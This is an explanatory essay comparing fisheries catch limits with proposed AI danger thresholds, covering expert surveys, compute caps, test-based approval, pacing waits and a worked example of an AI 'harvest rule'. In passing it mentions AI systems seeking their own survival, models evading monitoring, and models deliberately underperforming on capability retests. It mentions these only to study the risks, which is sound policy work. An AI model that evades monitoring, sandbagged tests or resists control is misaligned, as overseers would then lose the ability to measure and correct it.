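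That 5% is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could have a larger effect. In 2023 Amodei, who was not in the study, thought a slowdown made little sense. Three years later, after seeing faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, he was campaigning for one. The sceptics in the study had said they found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The groups were small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups does not measure disagreement among experts in general.

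Much of the disagreement concerned what would follow from very capable AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The groups also gave similar odds of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Two such groups could accept the same capability test and score but still want danger thresholds that AI would reach centuries apart.

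Larger surveys find that worry is widespread but uneven. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. These percentages are too unreliable to base a buffer on, since they vary by 13 percentage points with the wording.

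*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the reasons for their views. Their answers fell into two clusters: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may cause concern, but concerned people are also more likely to learn them, and a one-time survey can't separate these effects. Both surveys predate the events of 2026 that changed Amodei's mind.

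### One model, two releases

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Any test of the model's full ability would give both the same score, so both are on the same side of any capability threshold.

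Fable and Mythos carry different risks of misuse, and Mythos may not be the more dangerous version even though it has fewer safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that Fable has 20 million users, that one in a million wants to make a weapon, and that the safeguards stop 90% of those who try. Fable would then help two people, compared with 20 if it had no safeguards. If Mythos has 50,000 users and vetting keeps out none of the malicious ones, the expected number of people it helps is 0.05. In a fishery, by contrast, a tonne of spawning fish contributes the same to the stock's survival whichever boats have licences.

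The four positions differ on how to treat the two releases. For Yudkowsky and Soares, they are one danger, because filters on users' requests don't change what the model itself might do. A company concerned about misuse has good reason to treat them separately. The distinction matters little for automated research, because that happens inside Anthropic, where staff can use a model before either version is on sale. Kapoor and colleagues could cite the releases in support of their view, because Anthropic changed the risk by deciding who could use the model and for what.

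Safeguards can also change faster than capabilities. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it passed queries on some risky topics to a weaker model, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). In September, Anthropic let every Fable 5.1 user search source code for security flaws. A regulator who watched only the capability score would not have noticed that decision. If someone stole the model, though, only its capability would matter.

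One answer is to set two lines, one for what a model can do and one for how well its safeguards hold, much as ICES has reference points for both fishing pressure and stock size. The capability line would still be useful as a trigger for requiring safeguards of a certain strength, but as a cap it would either ban both Fable and Mythos or allow both.

Even judging capability requires a clearer threshold than Anthropic has published. Mythos 5.2 helped teams of experts with two demanding scientific exercises, and graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to match their results without it, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that these results fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but complained that nobody had said what number would have met it.

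### Why overfishing hurts fishers

Fishing crews have a reason to accept a danger line that AI developers may lack. If a fleet keeps taking a fixed fraction f of the stock each year, Schaefer's equation settles where growth equals the catch, at B = K(1 − f/r). The invented stock, with K = 1,000,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, gives these results:

| Fishing rate | Stock in the long run (tonnes) | Yearly catch in the long run (tonnes) |
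| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 750,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.2 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.3 | 250,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The long-run catch peaks at a certain fishing rate, and a fleet that exceeds that rate eventually works harder for fewer fish. But the loss takes years to appear. If the fleet raises its rate from 0.2 to 0.3, it lands 150,000 tonnes in the first year, and its annual catch stays above the old 100,000 tonnes for seven years. Its total catch doesn't fall behind what it would have landed at the old rate until the 19th year. A crew with a loan to repay, or a country that expects its neighbours to take whatever it leaves, may well choose the extra fish.

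AI development has no known peak of this kind. A more capable model usually earns its developer more, and building it doesn't make the next one worse. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog essay, uses this difference to contrast fishing with the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. In the essay's model of fishing, a country gains at first by overfishing while others hold back, but the gains shrink as the stock does, and eventually every country does best if they all hold back. With AGI, a country that breaks an agreement to hold back could keep its lead and add to it.

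The essay makes fisheries sound more cooperative than they are, since the states that fish mackerel have had many years to reach that conclusion and still catch more than scientists advise. It also raises a good objection to its own argument, which is that a developer gains from racing ahead only if it can keep control of its model. If developers became convinced that they couldn't, their interests would look more like those of fishers. For now, Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the companies about whether developers can keep control.

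Fisheries scientists can also learn from failure, because many stocks have collapsed while others survived to be studied. Whether people can learn from AI failures in the same way depends on the danger. Hacking and fraud happen often enough for regulators to compare years and countries, so people who fear misuse or careless deployment could in time use data to set a limit. An AI catastrophe of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would leave nobody to revise the estimate. Amodei's concern falls between these cases. Smaller incidents may give warning, but nobody knows how well an attack by a mildly dangerous swarm would predict one by a much more capable swarm.

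Regulators can also close a fishery, though recovery can take a generation and isn't certain even then. Canada reopened a small commercial fishery for northern cod in 2024, 32 years after the collapse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it the same day, but no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it, or a better training method once it has been published. Regulators could use an approximate limit for the parts of AI development they can reverse, as they do for fisheries. For the irreversible parts, they would have to set the limit correctly before anyone exceeds it, when they have the least evidence about where it should be.

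### Agreement on a number without agreement on reasons

Perhaps the parties don't need to agree on the danger. In a 1995 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. For instance, people can agree to protect an endangered species even if some think it has rights, others think it may be useful and others believe God made it. Judges who disagree about the purpose of a law can still decide a case the same way. Such agreements let people act together without giving up their deep convictions.

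Tuna fishermen who wanted access to foreign waters and salmon fishermen who wanted foreigners kept out both supported maximum sustainable yield. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in a 2021 paper that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its distant ones could likewise support some of the same policies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists their paper among many attempts to map the debate.

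The four positions overlap enough for such an agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop, Amodei wants time for safety work to catch up, and a company worried about misuse could use the same time to strengthen its safeguards. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, grant that slowing change can provide valuable time. All of them might accept a three-month pause before the release of a much more capable model, without having to state its purpose.

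People who can't agree on a purpose often base a number on past practice. When the US Sentencing Commission wrote its guidelines in the 1980s, its members disagreed about what punishment was for, so they started from the sentences judges had been giving. Some danger lines in fisheries and the compute thresholds in law have similar origins. Everyone may accept a number chosen this way, but the method gives them no way to tell when the number has become wrong.

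This happens quickly with AI. Suppose the four camps agree to cap the compute used in training runs, and then one of the following happens. The entries show what each position implies, since its holders have not negotiated such a cap.

| New development | General capability | Specific misuse | Automated AI research | Deployment and institutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods improve, so a given ability takes a third of the compute | Lower the cap | Lower it if a dangerous ability now fits underneath | Lower it, especially if AI found the improvement | Little reason to change it |
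| Safeguards stop more misuse | No change | Raise the cap | No change | Perhaps raise it |
| Banks and hospitals improve their defences | No change | Raise the cap | No change | Raise the cap |

The parties could accept every fact in the left-hand column and still disagree about whether to move the cap up or down. In fisheries, scientists can work out how to move a limit from the reason it was set. When ICES changed its estimate of natural deaths among mackerel, it recalculated the stock and the reference points using the same idea of danger, and the countries involved didn't have to decide again what danger to guard against.

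Sunstein thought shallow agreement helps when views change, because people can revise a decision without giving up a theory. Courts do this well, but they have judges with the authority to settle each new case, and they can wait years for cases to arrive. If methods improve threefold a year, an AI cap needs revision almost as soon as the parties have agreed on it.

They could agree in advance on a formula that lowers the cap as methods improve. But such a formula would build in Yudkowsky and Soares's view that capability is the danger, so Kapoor and colleagues would have good reason to refuse it. They could instead trust one body to make the revisions, as the blue whiting states trust ICES, but that body would need to be told what to protect, as ICES has been.

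Or the parties could negotiate a new number every year, as fisheries ministers do. The default if they failed to agree would matter a great deal. If the old cap stayed in force, better methods would steadily weaken it, so parties who wanted a looser limit could get one by refusing to negotiate.

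## Turning the numbers into binding limits

A stock estimate restricts fishing only once a rule converts it into a catch limit in tonnes and governments accept both the rule and the assessor. AI has no such rule in law, because the compute thresholds in American and European statutes trigger duties but don't prohibit anything. Rules that would do so are still proposals, some of which would cap the compute used in a training run, make permission depend on test results, or limit how quickly one model can help build the next.

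### Caps on training compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted the strictest proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these rules. People could keep using existing models, but the ban might last decades.

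The figure is low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think a threshold set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. Even in 2025, their threshold was below the compute used to train some openly available models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They expect better methods to make models at the threshold more capable before any treaty takes effect, so the draft treaty also restricts research on such methods.

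Inspectors would enforce the cap by tracking chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule but would struggle to break the prohibition.

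Limits on compute had been proposed before this draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above an agreed compute threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would work through export controls, licences or the chips themselves. The 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, suggested a much looser cap. It would allow up to 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a model, about the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. The cap is meant to prevent systems that exceed people in autonomy, generality and intelligence at the same time, while still allowing narrower tools.

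Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times the institute's. If methods improve threefold a year, that gap equals more than six years of progress.

The main objection to both figures is that neither comes from a measurement of danger. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These included models that had advanced the frontier. Aguirre's cap would not have stopped them, and even the 10^26 triggers in state law could miss them.

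A few days earlier, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, had criticised a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the cutoff was a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models and would burden small developers. Both men could be right if other companies train much larger models than Anthropic does. But their figures differ more than tenfold, and no independent body has checked either. If Sacks is right about leading models, the cutoff is low. If Anthropic's models are typical, it is within about a factor of ten of the compute used for the best models.

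### Permission that depends on tests

A regulator could instead decide case by case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments might build on existing duties to report large training runs. A government could next require a risk assessment before a run, and later a regulator's approval, as is required for rocket launches and some biological experiments. After training, the regulator could use independent tests to decide whether to allow release. Like Heim and Koessler, Belfield would still use compute to select which models to review.

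The developer would present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plants need. The main objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) is that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model capable of serious harm. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while companies pressed them to accept the safety case. Dangerous development could then continue with official approval.

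Westover also compares the method to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. That is a good objection to a test with only two outcomes. ICES's harvest rule, however, starts to lower the fishing rate well before the danger line, and an AI rule could likewise shrink the permitted step as models approached a danger line of their own. A graded rule would not address another of Westover's worries, that spies could steal a company's methods while it waited for permission to use them.

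Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something closer to a harvest rule. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, welcome the idea but point out that developers could cheat, since one could surely build a very capable model that had poor perplexity because it never used the letter Z.

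Such a model would do badly on ordinary text. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability nine million times too low. Its loss rises by ln(9,000,000)/200, or 0.08. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, increasing compute a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, lowers loss by the same amount. An inspector could notice that a letter was missing from the training text, but might mistake a subtler change for an ordinary design choice.

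Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

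| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse, and that a limit on pre-training would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track overall ability after all training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much a model speeds up AI research. Tracking overall ability would correct the ordering in the table, but he doesn't propose a limit for any of these measures.

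### Limits on pace

The third approach limits how fast developers advance AI capabilities without setting a final level. In July 2026, over 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* within a day or so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*), but did not specify when to use those tools. OpenAI endorsed it in similar terms, saying that the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

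That vagueness helped the letter gather support, but in November Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. Amodei's essay of that month supplied some detail. It proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. After finishing a model with much greater abilities, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

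The wait is meant to set a cutoff on AI's involvement in AI development, which is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up their chips' arithmetic, and Amodei doesn't object to that. He fears models that build their successors without any human understanding the process.

During the wait, researchers keep working with the previous model. If a company produced a stronger model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would leave them with the older one for three quarters of the time, and a 14-day wait for about an eighth. The delay to progress is therefore shorter than the waits added together. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated it with a model of AI progress, assuming that the wait started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement:

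| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. Lifland supports the wait but thinks it is much too short, because making superintelligent AI safe could take many years.

His colleagues want to limit research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes having auditors verify how each company divides its computing power, and capping the share used to make models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share starts at 64%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) suggests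 that the two limits can work together, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect later. But an auditor would have to decide which experiments count as safety research, and companies would have a strong incentive to apply that label too broadly.

Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The charge is that a company can use regulation to burden its competitors. It has some merit against the required tests and audits, which large companies can pay for more easily, especially if a low compute threshold brings in small developers. It fits the waiting period less well, because a company whose model is no better than existing ones wouldn't have to wait, while Anthropic would. But whoever defines "significantly greater capabilities" could still favor some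 companies, and the leading companies will have the most expertise to offer.

Westover also worries about capture, though he wants much stricter limits than Amodei does, while Sacks wants looser ones. Sacks argued in September that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on this with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability would help a hacked company that can sue, but a court can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that bankrupts the defendant or leaves no plaintiffs.

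### Whether a threshold has stopped anyone

No law has yet stopped a training run for being too large or a model for being too capable. Companies have come closer with their own rules. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for a time by pausing some internal work with it, but the model still reached customers.

Anthropic had made the clearest promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It never publicly paused a run under that promise, because it had the required protections ready when it released Claude Opus 4. The promise may still have had an effect, since the prospect of a pause gave the company a reason to finish those protections on time.

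In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the unconditional promise. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strictest requirements into the second group. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest security standards. The new version kept a narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic was leading the field and its executives thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also introduced the regular risk reports.

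Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign. He worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Kaplan argued in the same article that stopping unilaterally would have helped nobody while competitors raced ahead.

Fisheries offer some support for Kaplan. If one country leaves mackerel in the sea, its neighbours may catch them, as states that set quotas above the scientific advice know. But restraint by a leader can also slow its followers. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese developers learn from American models, by training on their answers or stealing their methods, so weaker American models would slow Chinese progress too. Amodei similarly says that responsible practices spread because recruits ask competitors to match them, which he calls a "Race to the Top"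 (Amodei). If so, competitors should also follow when a company abandons a practice.

The defence is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic did nine months later. It adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without requiring anything of its rivals (Parekh (2026), in *AI*). In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic was evidently willing to restrain itself alone when the sacrifice was small. The 2023 promise set no limit on how much Anthropic might have to give up, which made it more valuable as a safeguard and also harder to keep.

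### Who could be the assessor

ICES only advises and governments decide, so its scientists can report bad news without having to close a fishery, and ministers can't easily pretend the stock is larger than it is. ICES also has some independence from its clients, as it showed when it kept a minimum fishing rate from some of the states that fish mackerel out of its headline advice.

| Assessor | Access to what it assesses | Independence | Published methods | Acceptance |
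| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICES | Scientific surveys, plus catch records from fishing states | Sells no fish, but relies on scientists from fishing countries | Data, models and reference points for each stock | Rival fishing states use its estimates |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with developers, sometimes before release | Part of the British government | Test designs and results, without details that would help attackers | American developers cooperate; no authority in China |
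| EU AI Office | Can legally demand information and access | Part of the European Commission | A public code of practice for developers | Authority over models sold in the EU |
| The developer itself | Complete | None | Partial | Its competitors have no reason to trust it |

In AI, evaluators with more access tend to be less independent. A developer can run any test on any version of its model, but it has a financial stake in the results. The UK institute has no such stake, but it sees only what developers agree to show it. Fisheries scientists, by contrast, can tow a survey net on most fishing grounds without anyone's permission. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would come closer to having both access and independence, provided that companies didn't redact their findings as Anthropic redacted METR's.

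The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four, since it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It both assesses a model and decides what happens to it, two roles that fisheries keep separate. This makes it faster than ICES and the ministers together, but a developer or foreign government that disliked a decision could more easily dismiss the assessment behind it as political.

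None of these bodies is accepted by both the United States and China. The United States has its own testing system, but the threshold is classified, so Chinese officials couldn't check it. In September 2026, neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to regulate, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Belfield noted in 2024 that China had committed to creating an AI safety institute, and proposed building an international agency out of the network of national institutes. Countries that refused the agency's inspections would lose access to advanced chips. That is a strong incentive for most countries, but less so for China, which makes its own chips and already faces American export controls.

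Amodei mentions one sign of progress, a hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down safely because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. But that advantage gives China little reason to accept limits that would preserve it. The mackerel states have a similar dispute over their shares of the catch.

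Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with a technical body, but the United States and China would also verify compliance themselves, including through their intelligence agencies, so neither would have to trust a common assessor. That can work for counting chips, since both countries can count the chips in the same building. It works much less well for capability tests, because China would have to let American testers use its best models, or the United States would have to accept results it couldn't reproduce. A shared assessor would probably have to start with compute and leave capabilities until later, though compute is the poorer guide to danger.

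### A harvest rule for AI

The three designs can be combined because each serves a different purpose. The following example rule uses invented settings and covers only hacking. A complete system would need a similar rule for each danger.

A developer must submit any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, counting reinforcement learning and other later training. This threshold falls by a factor of 1.73 every six months, to match a threefold yearly improvement in methods. Once a model is submitted, assessors have 90 days to test it, and the developer may not use it for AI research during that time.

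The assessors measure the model's time horizon for hacking, at an 80% success rate, and multiply it by a correction for what tests have missed in the past. Governments set a danger line of 40 hours, and the assessors divide it by ICES's buffer:

buffered line = danger line ÷ exp(1.645σ)

The rule then sets how much more effective compute the next model may use.

permitted step = (buffered line ÷ corrected score)^(1/a), up to a maximum of 4

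The exponent a describes how quickly the hacking score grows with effective compute. If a is 0.5, a fourfold increase in compute doubles the score. The formula allows the largest increase in effective compute that should keep the next model's score from exceeding the buffered line. If the current model scores at or above that line, the developer may not build a stronger one for now. If it scores above the danger line, the developer may not release it either.

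A hypothetical developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds a quarter, for a total of 3.6 × 10^25. The rule selects this model, although a 10^26 trigger would miss it. Testers find that it can complete 10-hour tasks. Past tests have underestimated this figure by an average factor of 1.6, so the corrected score is 16 hours. With σ = 0.25, the buffered line is 40/1.51, or 26.5 hours. The permitted step is (26.5/16)², or 2.7.

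If the developer trains its next model six months later, better methods will supply a 1.73-fold gain, so the model may use 2.7/1.73 times as many operations as the last one, or about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer waits a year, the gain from better methods will slightly exceed the allowance, and the new model will have to use fewer operations than the last one.

Since the arithmetic can't be negotiated, people would bargain over the settings instead. The following table changes one setting at a time.

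| Setting | Permitted step |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 2.7 |
| Tests missed nothing (correction of 1) | 4, the maximum |
| Tests fell short threefold (correction of 3) | No stronger model |
| σ of 0.18, as for mackerel | 3.5 |
| σ of 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Score rises in proportion to effective compute (a = 1) | 1.7 |
| Danger line of 20 hours | No stronger model |

A committee could reach any answer from a standstill to the maximum step by choosing settings that sound reasonable. Evidence can narrow some of these choices. Retesting old models would give estimates of the correction and σ, at least for models that don't deliberately underperform. The assessors should make and publish these estimates and revise them every six months. The danger line, the 95% standard behind the 1.645 and the maximum step depend on how much risk people should accept, so governments should set them, as ministers would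 in a fishery. If governments can't agree on new figures, the old danger line stays in force and the compute line keeps falling.

The exponent a is the weakest setting, because it stands in for a forecast that scaling laws can't yet provide. Suppose the developer uses its full allowance and the next model completes 22-hour tasks instead of the expected 16.6. The corrected score is 35 hours, and there is about a 30% chance that the true figure is above the danger line. The rule stops further scaling, and the assessors raise their estimate of a from 0.5 to 0.78. With that estimate, they would have allowed a step of only 1.9. Fisheries scientists also revise their models after a bad surprise, but an AI model that exceeds its forecast remains available to anyone who has the file.

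The rule also has no natural way to end a closure. When ICES advises no catch, the remaining fish breed, the stock grows and the same formula eventually allows fishing again. A model that scores 35 hours this year, however, will score at least that next year, and better tools may raise the figure. To reopen, someone has to decide that the danger line can move, presumably because hospitals and power companies have better defences or because developers can monitor their models more reliably. Pachocki's proposal makes reopening depend on such a milestone, but nobody has yet said how to measure it.
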